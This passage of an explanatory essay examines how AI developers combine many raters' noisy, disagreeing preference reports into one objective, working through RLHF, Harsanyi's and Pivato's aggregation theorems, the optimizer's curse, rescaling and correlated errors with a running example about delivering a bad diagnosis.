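# Learning a Collective Objective from Many People's Noisy Preference Reports

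## What is being averaged, and why people's reports differ

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system learn what people want from the people themselves, instead of from rules that a programmer writes in advance. According to LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, Daniel Dewey suggested the approach in 2011, with an agent that weighs possible utility functions by their probability. When a system serves many people, its developers ask a large number of people to rate, rank or choose between answers, then combine the replies into one function, the social objective, which the system learns to maximise. Combining the replies is difficult because people disagree with each other and all of them make mistakes.

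The usual hope is that, with enough people, the mistakes cancel and what people want remains. This requires that the mistakes average out to zero, that no few of them are large enough to dominate the rest, and that people don't all make the same one.

### One question and two answers

Suppose a man has just had a bad diagnosis and asks an AI assistant what it means for him. The assistant could give a blunt answer, with the survival figures in the first sentence. Or it could give a gentle one, which starts with what the doctors can still do and holds the figures back until he asks. The developer shows both answers to 1,000 people and has each of them rate both, from 0 to 10, by how much they would want that answer in his place. Say that 600 people give the gentle answer a 7 and the blunt one a 6, while the other 400 give the blunt answer a 9 and the gentle one a 4. The assistant needs one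 policy. (It could ask each user which style they prefer, but somebody still has to pick what it does when it hasn't asked.)

The blunt answer averages 7.2 and the gentle one 5.8. The average favours bluntness even though most people prefer gentleness, because the 400 people who prefer bluntness do so by five points, while the other 600 prefer gentleness by only one. Whether that is the right policy depends on what these numbers measure.

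Some terms are needed here. The people who give the ratings are raters. A rater's utility, u, is how good an answer is for that person by that person's own values. The report, v, is the number the developer gets. The gap between them is the error, ε:

v = u + ε

The developer only ever observes v. Now imagine putting the same answer to the same rater many times, with the rater's memory wiped in between. The errors would scatter around some mean. If that mean isn't zero the rater has a bias, and asking again does nothing to remove it. The error variance measures how widely the errors scatter around their mean. Average welfare, the target of most of the schemes that matter here, is the mean of everybody's utility for an answer. As long as one rater's point is worth the same as another's, it follows by plain arithmetic that

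average report = average welfare + average error

This holds whatever the errors look like. The trouble is in the last term, and in the condition about points being worth the same.

### Three reasons for a 7 and a 4

Suppose one rater gives the gentle answer a 7 and another gives it a 4. They may want different things, with the first preferring some cushioning and the second finding it patronising. They may feel the same about the answer but use the scale differently. Or one of them may have made a mistake. For example, the second rater may have skimmed the text, read it at the end of a long shift, or been in good health and guessed wrongly how the illness would feel.

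Raters can differ in how they use a scale in two ways, but only one distorts the comparison between two answers. A rater who gives everything two points less than other people lowers both answers equally, so the comparison stays the same (provided every rater rates both). A rater who puts answers five points apart where someone else would put them one point apart does change the comparison. The economist John Harsanyi (2008) wrote in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that adding up people's utilities requires the same units but not the same zero. A rater's scale factor is the number that converts their units into comparable ones, and nobody observes it directly.

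With this in hand, go back to the 400 people who gave a 9 and a 4. Here are three stories about them.

| What explains the ratings of the 400 | Average welfare, blunt minus gentle |
|---|---|
| They want the blunt answer that much more | +1.4 |
| They stretch the scale, and one of their points is worth a fifth of anyone else's | −0.2 |
| They underrate the gentle answer by 4 points each | −0.2 |

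The same 2,000 ratings fit all three rows, but the best policy in the first row differs from the best policy in the other two. A single report is one equation with several unknowns. A rating of 4 could come from a utility of 4 with no error or a utility of 8 with an error of −4, and the scale factor is also unknown.

Having the same person rate many items helps, under some assumptions. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, describes the model used by Community Notes, a system in which users rate explanatory notes on social media posts. The model splits each rating into the rater's general generosity, the note's general quality, the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's, and a remainder, which is close to the division above. But the model treats the remainder as noise by assumption, so a preference peculiar to one rater and one note is counted as noise, just as an accidental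 click would be.

Researchers disagree about why people's reports usually differ. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025; the German word means "an end in itself"), which is about the preference datasets developers use to train language models, treats differences between raters as expressions of plural values rather than annotation errors. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) studies a case close to the diagnosis example, in which experts rate AI answers about mental health, and attributes their disagreement to the frameworks and norms they work from. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues instead that annotators' responses often represent no genuine preference at all. That would be a worse problem than a large error, because there would be no u for the report to be near, and v = u + ε would not describe the response. The Stanford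 chapter takes a less drastic position but lists many reasons why choices can differ from preferences, including habit, fatigue, context and strategy.

These positions are compatible, since each could be right about some raters and some questions. What the ratings alone can't supply is the proportions.

### Finding a fact and averaging wants

Much of the confidence that mistakes cancel out in a crowd comes from a different task, in which everyone judges the same fact imperfectly. The oldest result is the Marquis de Condorcet's, from 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it in modern form. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and independently of the others, then a larger (odd-numbered) group is more likely to reach the correct verdict by majority, and the probability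 approaches one as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 65 percent of the time with three voters and about 98 percent with 101.

The most famous case comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analysed 787 of their cards and reported a median guess of 1,207 pounds against a true weight of 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets, corrected the median to 1,208 pounds and the true weight to 1,197, and found that the mean guess was also exactly 1,197. The exact match was partly luck, because the guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds. Even if they were all independent and unbiased, the mean of 787 of them would typically miss by about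 2 pounds.

When people guess the ox's weight, u is the same number for everyone, and all the spread in the guesses is error. The average approaches the true weight if, given that weight, the guesses are independent, come from the same distribution, and are right on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the last condition both "suspicious" and essential. When people rate the two answers to the patient, u differs from person to person, so the spread in the ratings reflects differences in what people want as well as error.

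This changes what one may do with the data. To estimate the ox's weight, you could rely on the best butcher alone. A guess of 400 pounds is almost certainly a mistake, and discarding it improves the estimate. But a rater who makes no errors still knows only what she herself would want to hear, so no expert can replace the 1,000 raters, and a developer who drops the ratings furthest from the middle may be excluding people with unusual wants. Adding a rater also changes the average welfare being estimated, whereas adding a guesser doesn't change the ox's weight. The encyclopedia entry describes a separate family of theorems for this task, in which each voter tries to judge their own interest. Marcus Pivato's 2016 theorem is the one for summed utilities rather than majorities.

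Real ratings often involve both tasks at once. Whether patients who hear the figures early make better treatment decisions is a factual question, and a rater's 9 for the blunt answer may include a guess about it. Averaging combines these guesses as it would guesses about the ox, but does something entirely different with the rest of each rating, and no one has separated the two parts.

### Why a weighted sum

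If people truly want different things, why add up their utilities at all? The best-known argument is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns gambles, that is, options whose outcomes are uncertain. Assume that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and summing. Assume that the social ranking works by expected utility as well. And assume that it respects unanimity: if a gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good socially, and if it is also better for someone, it is better socially. Then there are positive weights a₁, a₂ and so on such that the social ranking follows

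a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) use an example about fruit to show why a social ranking adds up individual values. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Their fruit is decided by one of two coin flips. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Both are therefore indifferent between the flips, so by unanimity the flips are socially equal. If the social ranking works by expected utility, the value of pleasing both plus the value of pleasing neither must equal the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob. When the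 value of pleasing neither is set at zero, the value of pleasing both is the sum of the values of pleasing each alone.

The argument has some force for AI. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* points out that a system that merges preferences in any way other than a weighted sum can make a choice that is bad for every person. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more.) The result also holds approximately when unanimity does. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proved that if a social utility function violates unanimity by at most some amount, it lies within half that amount of a weighted sum.

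The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A person's choices between gambles fix their utilities only up to the choice of unit, so one can multiply all of Ann's utilities by ten, divide her weight by ten, and leave every social comparison unchanged. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi against his best-known critics but accepts that separate rankings for separate people provide no standard for comparing one person's units with another's, and that Harsanyi established at most a weighted version of utilitarianism. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This principle assumes that we can compare levels of well-being between people.

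So the theorem does not help decide whether the points of the 400 should count in full or at a fifth. Someone has to make that comparison. Harsanyi thought such comparisons were meaningful, but he expected people to sometimes get them significantly wrong, especially between people from different cultural and social backgrounds. Once the scale factors are settled, maximising the sum is equivalent to maximising the mean for a fixed population.

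### From choices to an objective

In practice developers more often ask raters to choose between two answers than to score them. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions. They then show raters pairs of answers, record which one each rater picks, and fit a reward model to the picks, a function that gives any answer a score. Finally they train the language model to produce answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. To get from picks to scores they mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater picks answer x over answer y is

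P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

Here β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly choices depend on utility differences. With β = 1, a rater for whom the gentle answer is better by one unit picks it 73 percent of the time, and one for whom it is better by three units picks it 95 percent of the time. With β = 2, a one-unit difference raises the rate to 88 percent. Fitting the reward model uses the same formula to infer score differences from choices. If 600 of the 1,000 raters pick the gentle answer and β = 1, its score is ln(600/400), or about 0.41, higher than the blunt one's.

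That 0.41 has two different readings. All 1,000 raters may slightly prefer the gentle answer and often err, or 600 may firmly want it and 400 firmly not, with nobody erring. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that the standard approach implicitly adopts the first reading, treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. On the second reading, the reward model is a voting rule that the developer has chosen without a debate about voting rules. In an idealised setting, it ranks answers by their Borda count, the rate at which each beats the answers it is compared with. RLHF is now only one part of what developers do to a model after its initial training, as Lambert says, but it is the main method for handling preferences too subtle to write down, such as how a patient wants to hear bad news.

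## Proofs about averaging reported utilities

Suppose the developer asks everyone in the population for ratings, and so holds a report from each person for each answer. The obvious social objective is the average of those reports. The economist Marcus Pivato has given the most direct argument that this works. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, starts from three familiar complaints about adding up utilities in practice. Nobody knows exactly how to compare one person's units with another's, nobody can observe utilities accurately, and people misjudge their own. Pivato argues that these problems "almost disappear" in a large population, given some statistical assumptions. (For a fourth complaint, that people exaggerate on purpose, he mostly points to other work.)

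### The assumptions

Take a population of I people. Person i has a utility uᵢ(a) for option a and a scale factor cᵢ. The target is average welfare:

U(a) = (1/I) × Σ cᵢuᵢ(a)

The developer can compute only the average report:

V(a) = (1/I) × Σ vᵢ(a), where vᵢ(a) = uᵢ(a) + εᵢ(a)

The developer picks the option with the highest V and hopes that its U is close to the highest available. Pivato makes three assumptions, which he labels U1, U2 and U3.

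**U1.** The scale factors are independent random numbers with a mean of 1 and a variance of at most σc². Each person has a definite scale factor, and the randomness represents the developer's ignorance of it. U1 rules out a link between what people want and how they use the scale. In the earlier example, 400 raters gave the blunt answer a 9 and the gentle one a 4. If one of their points is worth a fifth of anyone else's, their scale factors average a fifth of other people's, and U1 fails.

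Pivato adds in a footnote that assuming a mean of 1 loses no generality, because one can absorb any other mean into the person's utilities. But the developer would then have to multiply that person's reports by the same number, and so would have to know it. A mean that is the same for everybody causes no problem, whatever its value. Pivato (2016), in *Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules*, restates the model with one common mean.

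**U2.** For each option, people's errors are independent of each other and of the scale factors, with mean zero and variance at most σε². This rules out mistakes that people share, and also bias, such as healthy people each underrating the gentle answer by four points. One person's errors on different answers may be linked, as when a rater in a bad mood marks everything down. The proof would also work under the slightly weaker assumption that the average bias is the same for every option, because such a bias shifts all the averages equally and doesn't change the winner. Independence is harder to drop, and Pivato wrote in 2016 that the data suggest such assumptions are false.

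**U3.** For each option, the average of people's squared utilities stays below a fixed number M², however large the population. Without this bound, a few people could have so much at stake that uncertainty about their scale factors would outweigh everything else. U3 limits any one person's utility only loosely. With M = 5 and 600,000 people, it could be almost 3,900 if everyone else's were near zero.

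None of the three restricts what people want. Their wants can be polarised, or clustered by age or religion, and the theorem still applies.

### From one person's error to a population size

Subtract the average report from average welfare:

U(a) − V(a) = (1/I) × Σ [(cᵢ − 1)uᵢ(a) − εᵢ(a)]

Every term in the sum has a mean of zero, because cᵢ averages 1 and εᵢ averages 0. The variance of person i's term is at most uᵢ(a)²σc² + σε². The terms are independent, so their variances add, and dividing a sum by I divides its variance by I². With U3 this gives

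variance of U(a) − V(a) ≤ (M²σc² + σε²) / I

So the gap between what the developer sees and what the developer wants shrinks as the population grows. Pivato bounds the probability of a large gap using Chebyshev's inequality, by which the chance that a random quantity lands further than t from its mean is at most its variance divided by t². Let δ be the shortfall in average welfare that the developer will tolerate. The chance that U(a) and V(a) differ by more than δ/2 is at most 4(M²σc² + σε²)/(Iδ²).

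Now call the option with the highest average report a\*, and the option that is truly best b\*. The developer's loss is

U(b\*) − U(a\*) = [U(b\*) − V(b\*)] + [V(b\*) − V(a\*)] + [V(a\*) − U(a\*)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, since a\* has the highest V. A loss of more than δ therefore requires U and V to differ by more than δ/2 at either a\* or b\*. If the developer accepts a probability p of such a loss, each of these two events may have a probability of p/2. Solving for the population gives

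I(δ, p) = 8(M²σc² + σε²) / (pδ²)

In Pivato's example, utilities lie between −9 and 9, with M = 5, σc² = 1 and σε² = 5. The developer tolerates a shortfall of 0.2, about 1.1 percent of the range, and wants to be 99 percent sure of staying within it. The formula gives 8 × (25 + 5) / (0.01 × 0.04) = 600,000 people.

Most of that number comes from not knowing the scale factors, which accounts for 25 of the 30 in the brackets. Even perfectly accurate reports would therefore need 500,000 people. Part of the 25 depends on the arbitrary choice of where zero is placed on the scale, because that choice changes M. On a scale from 0 to 10, M could be as high as 10. Subtracting 5 from everyone's utilities changes no comparison between options, but it lowers M to at most 5 and the M² term to a quarter.

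Chebyshev's inequality also gives a very loose bound, since it has to hold for every distribution with the given variance. If the gap between U and V is roughly normally distributed, as averages over many people often are, about 24,000 people would be enough for two options.

### The winner is not a fixed option

There is a mistake in the proof. The variance bound holds for an option named in advance, but a\* is the option with the highest average report, so it depends on the errors. The average error for any fixed option has a mean of zero, but a\* probably came top partly because people happened to overrate it. Something similar applies to b\*, because which option is truly best depends on the unknown scale factors.

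The argument has a gap, and the formula itself is also wrong, as an artificial example shows. Say 100,000 people each type in a number for each of 1,000 answers. One answer is worth 0.21 to everyone and the other 999 are worth 0. Everybody's points are worth the same, so σc² is zero, and with σε² = 5 and the same δ and p as before, the formula gives exactly 100,000 people. Suppose the errors are almost entirely typing slips. About one rating in 97 million is too high by 22,000, and all the others are too low by a tiny amount that brings the mean error to zero. The variance of the errors is then the required 5.

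These people supply 100 million ratings, so the dataset contains about one slip on average. A single slip raises an answer's average by 0.22, which is enough to beat the best answer. The chance that at least one of the 999 worthless answers benefits from a slip is about 64 percent, but according to the 2013 theorem, the chance of a loss above 0.2 should be under 1 percent.

The repair is to make sure that U and V are close for every option at once, so that it no longer matters how a\* and b\* came to be chosen. The chance that at least one of N options goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances (this is called a union bound). That gives

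I ≥ 4N(M²σc² + σε²) / (pδ²)

Pivato made this repair himself when restating the theorem from its published version, Pivato (2016), *Statistical Utilitarianism*. He replaced the 8 with 4N and made the list of options finite. The original figure of 600,000 people still holds for two options. With 1,000 options, the method would need 300 million people, most of the US population, to rate 1,000 answers each, so it is of limited use.

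Fortunately, the dependence on N is this bad only when errors can be enormous. Suppose instead that each person's contribution to the gap has thin tails, meaning that large values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance s² (the technical term is sub-Gaussian). The chance of a large average error then falls exponentially with the population, and the requirement becomes

I ≥ (8s²/δ²) × ln(2N/p)

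The bound now depends on the number of options only through its logarithm. With s² = 30 and the rest of Pivato's example unchanged, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Number of options | People needed if only the variance has a limit | People needed with thin tails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600,000 | 36,000 |
| 1,000 | 300 million | 73,000 |
| 1 million | 300 billion | 115,000 |

If a form accepts only ratings from 0 to 10, the errors are automatically thin-tailed, because no rating can be off by more than 10. The developer must still assume something similar about the scale factors.

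Even thin tails don't help when there are infinitely many options. Pivato's 2013 theorem explicitly allows this case, but it fails completely there. Suppose one option is worth 0.5 to everybody, and everybody rates it correctly. Infinitely many other options are worth 0, and each person overrates or underrates each of them by 1, depending on a separate coin flip. All three assumptions hold. The chance that all I people overrate a given worthless option is 1 in 2^I, but with infinitely many such options, some are certain to get a 1 from everyone. A worthless option therefore always wins, however large the population.

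### Searching for the highest score

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the underlying effect the optimizer's curse. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the option you choose will be too high on average, because you chose it for being high. For example, suppose all the answers are equally good and 1,000 people rate each one, with independent, normally distributed errors of variance 5. The expected excess of the winner's average report over its true value is about 0.04 with two answers and about 0.23 with 1,000.

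If all the answers are equally good, the developer loses nothing by choosing one with an inflated score, though it will turn out worse than its score suggested. Inflated scores lead to worse choices when some averages are noisier than others. Suppose that the answers' true averages scatter around 5 with a variance of 0.25, and that individual ratings scatter around an answer's true average with a variance of 5. Answer A scores 6.5 with 500 raters, and answer B scores 6.8 with 20. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, pulling noisier estimates harder. If both distributions are normal, A's estimate falls to about 6.4 and B's to 5.9, so A is the better choice despite its lower score.

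Training a language model to score well on a reward model is a search of this kind over possible answers. If an answer consists of 100 word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers. The thin-tailed formula then gives a requirement of only about 6.5 million people, but each of them would have to rate every possible answer.

In practice, people rate a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and the reward model extrapolates to the rest. If it overrates an unusual answer that no one has seen, there are no independent errors to offset the mistake. More raters help only to the extent that they improve the extrapolation. But the reward model will make almost the same error on two answers that differ by a comma, so a search over 10⁴⁷⁰ answers has far fewer than 10⁴⁷⁰ independent chances to find an answer that is overrated by chance. How many fewer has to be measured,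 because it doesn't follow from the proofs.

So the number of raters alone isn't enough to judge whether averaging will work. A population large enough to choose between two policies on bad news may be far too small to choose the best of a million drafts.

### Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1

The unknown scale factors account for five sixths of the people in Pivato's example, so it is natural to try to standardise them. Relative utilitarianism does this by stretching or shrinking each person's utilities until the worst option gets a 0 and the best gets a 1. If wᵢ is person i's utility in truly comparable units, the rescaled utility is

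uᵢ(a) = (wᵢ(a) − person i's lowest w) / (person i's highest w − person i's lowest w)

and the social objective is the sum of these. It also limits how much anyone can gain by exaggerating.

The denominator is the difference between the person's highest and lowest utilities for the options on the list. It now serves as the scale factor cᵢ, and Pivato calls it the intensity of the person's preferences. Rescaling removes intensity from the data. According to Pivato's Proposition 3, this hardly matters in a large population if the intensities satisfy U1. He assumes accurate reports here, so σε² is zero, and no rescaled utility exceeds 1, so M = 1. The required population is then 8σc²/(pδ²). With σc² = 1 and p = 0.01, getting within 5 percent of the average person's range requires 320,000 people. For more than two options, 4N again replaces the 8.

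The argument depends mostly on U1, because it implies that people who prefer one option don't, on average, care more than people who prefer another. In the example of the blunt and gentle answers, there are only two options, so everyone's favourite gets a 1 and the other gets a 0. The gentle answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4, whereas the raw ratings favoured the blunt one by 1.4 points. With two options, relative utilitarianism is majority voting. It treats the 400 as people who use the scale more freely, even if they really did care five times as much.

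The result also depends on what else is on the list. If we add a third answer, so callous that all 1,000 raters give it a 0, the 600 have rescaled utilities of 1 for the gentle answer and 0.86 for the blunt one, and the 400 have 0.44 and 1. The blunt answer then wins by 0.91 to 0.78. Adding an option that nobody wants has reversed the decision, because the 600 can now show that they don't mind bluntness very much. It is debatable whether this is a defect or an improvement, but it means that whoever draws up the list influences the outcome.

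With a long enough list of options, rescaling can fail even when U1 holds. Suppose people are paired and each pair has one prize. Each person's best outcome is getting the prize and their worst is going without, so everyone reports 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Everyone rates another option, sharing all the prizes, at 0.51. Any way of handing out whole prizes averages 0.5, so relative utilitarianism picks sharing. But if a random half of the people have an intensity of 1.5 and the rest 0.5, giving each prize to the keener person in the pair yields an average welfare of about 0.625, compared with about 0.51 for sharing. The loss doesn't shrink as the population grows, because the number of ways to hand out the prizes grows too, and one of them always favors the keener person in every pair.

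No planner could have done better with those reports. The economist Abba Lerner made a similar argument in 1944, which Pivato cites as a forerunner. Lerner held that if we don't know who gets the most out of money, and if each extra pound matters less the more a person already has, then an equal division has the highest expected total utility. Lerner identified the best guess under ignorance, and Pivato makes the stronger claim that with many people the best guess is nearly as good as a choice made with full knowledge, provided the list of options is short relative to the population.

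In the 2016 version, Pivato also lets people misjudge their own rescaled utilities, and the required population becomes 4N(σc² + σε²)/(pδ²). But he assumes that everyone correctly gives 0 to their worst option and 1 to their best. Some assumption like this is unavoidable on a scale with fixed ends, because a person whose utility is already at the top can only err downwards, so their error can average zero only if they never err. When there are only two options, one is each person's best and the other their worst, so the assumption implies that nobody makes mistakes.

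### When unanimity almost holds

Pivato's proofs start with people's reports and work towards a social objective. One can also start with a finished objective and ask whether it resembles a weighted sum of people's utilities. Harsanyi's theorem answers this exactly for an objective that always respects unanimity. An objective learned from noisy reports will sometimes violate unanimity, so Nascimento's approximate version of the theorem is useful here.

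In Harsanyi's setting, let t be the largest margin by which the objective scores one gamble above another that everybody finds at least as good. By the theorem, the objective is within t/2 of a weighted sum of people's utilities, with no negative weights, plus a constant. If the gambles are over a finite list of outcomes, even the closest such approximation differs from the objective by t/2 somewhere, so the bound cannot be improved.

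Suppose that a reward model favours long answers, although no one cares about length. If its worst violation of unanimity is to score the longest version of an answer 2 points above an equally good short version, then the closest weighted sum differs from the reward model by 1 point. The developer could discover this by looking for pairs that everyone regards as equal, without knowing anyone's scale factor.

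If the average report is within δ/2 of average welfare for every option, as in the union bound, it can violate unanimity by at most δ. Accurate averaging therefore produces near-unanimity. Nascimento's theorem covers the opposite direction, from near-unanimity to a sum.

The opposite direction yields less, however. If t is as large as the whole spread of the objective's scores, the result is trivial, because a constant with all the weights at zero is close enough. Nascimento gives an example with two people whose preferences are exactly opposed and an objective that tracks something else, where no weighted sum comes closer than a constant. Like Harsanyi's theorem, the result holds in any units, including the scale from 0 to 1, so it can't help with choosing them. Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe an older dispute about the meaning of Harsanyi's sum, in which Amartya Sen and others denied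 that it is utilitarian at all, for technical reasons connected with the theory of utility Harsanyi used.

More importantly for a developer, some of the weights can be zero. An objective that copies one rater's utilities and gives the other 999 raters zero weight never violates unanimity in this sense, so t is zero and the fit to a weighted sum is perfect. A test based on unanimity could detect a reward model that favors length, but would miss one that had learned only a single person's preferences.

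## Proofs about shared and unequal errors

Pivato's 2013 theorem assumes that people's errors are independent, but raters who have watched the same hospital dramas may all err in the same direction when they judge how a bad diagnosis feels. The theorem also weights every report equally, although some raters make much larger errors than others.

### How many independent raters a crowd is worth

Suppose n people rate an answer, each person's error has variance σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances in it. Here that means n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n², as before, gives

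variance of the average error = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As n grows, the second term in the last bracket shrinks to zero and the first stays the same. When ρ is positive, we can picture each error as a part that is the same for everybody plus a private part. The shared part has variance ρσ², which averaging does not reduce.

With m independent raters, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of raters:

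m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For any positive ρ, m can't exceed 1/ρ.

| Error correlation (ρ) | Worth of 100 raters | Worth of 1,000 raters | Worth of 1 million raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

You would hardly notice a correlation of 0.05 between two people, but it makes 1,000 raters count as about 20 independent ones, and the next 999,000 add less than half a rater. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) is the classic statement of this result. It shows that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and calls the upper bounds "remarkably low". *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) gives the result in the form above.

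In Pivato's example, errors have a variance of 5 and the developer tolerates a shortfall of 0.2. With ρ = 0.05, the shared part has a variance of 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.5. If two answers' true averages differ by 0.2, and the shared errors on them are normally distributed and independent of each other, a crowd of 600,000 will pick the worse answer about 39 percent of the time, and so will a crowd of 600 million. If the shared error is the same on both answers, as when everybody is in a bad mood, it cancels out. So the relevant correlation is between people's errors about the *difference* between two answers.

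A high effective number of raters doesn't guarantee an accurate average. When σ² = 5 and ρ = 0.05, the shared part of the variance is 0.25 and the private part is 4.75. If the raters become more careless and the private part doubles to 9.5, the correlation falls to about 0.026 and the ceiling on the effective number of raters rises from 20 to 39. But the average of a large crowd is as inaccurate as before, because the shared part is still 0.25.

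The formula also has to use the correlation between people's errors, which can differ from the correlation between their forecasts. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, but some of that may reflect the truth they were all forecasting. Two perfect forecasters, for example, would always agree without sharing any errors.

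When questions have known answers, researchers can isolate the errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) did this for nine language models that grade text in place of people. It reports an average error correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Asking one judge repeatedly also adds little information. For the most self-consistent model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings were equivalent to 1.116 independent ratings, and twenty were equivalent to 1.123.

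### A bias that everybody shares

Now suppose that everyone's error on some answer has the same mean, b. The average error is then b plus the average of the private errors, and its mean squared size is

b² + σ²/n

where σ² is now the variance of the private errors. Only the second term depends on the number of raters. If healthy people each underrate the gentle answer by 4 points, 1,000 of them underrate it by 4 on average, and so do a million.

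Adding raters can make a shared error more misleading, because the average looks more precise to the developer. With a private variance of 5, the average of 1,000 ratings has a standard error of about 0.07, even though it is 4 points off. The standard error is calculated from the spread between raters, which an error they all share does not change.

On a single answer, the part of the error that raters share is a constant, so it acts as a shared bias. Over many answers, it may be positive on some and negative on others, and it then appears as a correlation between raters. A developer who has ratings of only one answer therefore can't estimate ρ.

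### Errors that spread between acquaintances

Real raters don't all have the same correlation with one another. A more general version of the formula holds for any pattern:

variance of the average error = (average variance)/n + (1 − 1/n) × (average covariance)

The average covariance runs over all pairs of different people. If raters live in households of four, with an error correlation of 0.8 inside a household and none outside it, then 1,000 raters are worth 1,000/(1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 294, independent ones, and a million are worth about 294,000. Suppose instead that half of all raters follow the same celebrity doctor, and that followers' errors have a correlation of only 0.2. About a quarter of all pairs are pairs of followers, so the average correlation is about 0.05, and no such crowd is worth more than 20 independent raters, however large it is. The weaker correlation does more damage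 because it affects far more pairs.

Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved a theorem for crowds of the first kind. His voters face a question with one correct answer, and the outcome depends only on the average of their votes, as in majority voting, the Borda count and plain averaging of numbers. He assumes that each voter's expected vote points to the correct answer, that the average variance of the votes grows more slowly than the population, if it grows at all, and that the average covariance between errors goes to zero as the population grows. Under these assumptions, the probability that the outcome falls within any chosen distance of the correct answer approaches one as the population grows.

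Negative covariances help because opposite mistakes by different factions offset each other. Pivato sees this as an argument for a free press and adversarial trials.

He then asks which social networks meet the condition on covariance. If only acquaintances share errors, and there is a limit to how strongly they do, the condition holds if the average number of acquaintances grows more slowly than the population. For example, if everyone has 150 acquaintances and an error correlation of 0.3 with each, a million people are equivalent to about 22,000 independent raters. Networks in which a few people have very many acquaintances can also meet the condition, as long as the average number stays finite. The condition fails if every pair of people has the same fixed chance of knowing each other, because the average number of acquaintances then grows in proportion to the population.

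Errors may also be correlated between people who don't know each other, if the covariance shrinks fast enough with their distance in the network. If each step outwards reaches ten times as many people as the step before, the covariance must shrink by more than a factor of ten per step. On a flat grid, where people know only their immediate neighbours, the number of people r steps away is 4r, so any constant rate of decay is enough.

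Discussion is another way for errors to spread. In the model that Pivato uses, each person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own opinion and other people's. Let dⱼ be person j's total influence, meaning the sum of the weights that everybody, including j, puts on j's opinion. A little algebra gives

average opinion after discussion = (1/n) × Σ dⱼvⱼ

If everyone's total influence is 1, discussion leaves the average unchanged. If nobody's total influence exceeds D, and errors were independent before discussion, a group of n people is still worth at least n/D independent raters. Pivato proves more generally that discussion with limited influence preserves his conditions. But if everyone gives a tenth of their weight to one commentator, a tenth of that commentator's error enters the average, and the group can never do better than 100 independent raters.

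These results apply to questions with one correct answer. When people want different things, limiting each person's influence is not enough. In the earlier example, 600 raters give the gentle answer 7 and the blunt one 6, while 400 give them 4 and 9. Suppose these scores are their true utilities and a point means the same for everyone. Without discussion, the averages are 5.8 for gentle and 7.2 for blunt. If the raters talk first, and each of the 600 has a total influence of 1.5 while each of the 400 has only 0.25, the averages become 6.7 and 6.3. The gentle answer now wins because the people who prefer it are more influential, even though nobody has made a mistake and no one has much influence individually.

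The variance formula also applies to wants, because it involves only the errors. So in Pivato's 2013 theorem, one can replace the assumption that people's errors are independent with the much weaker condition that their average covariance vanishes. The errors must still have a mean of zero, and the result still depends on the number of options.

### Everyone reads the same evidence

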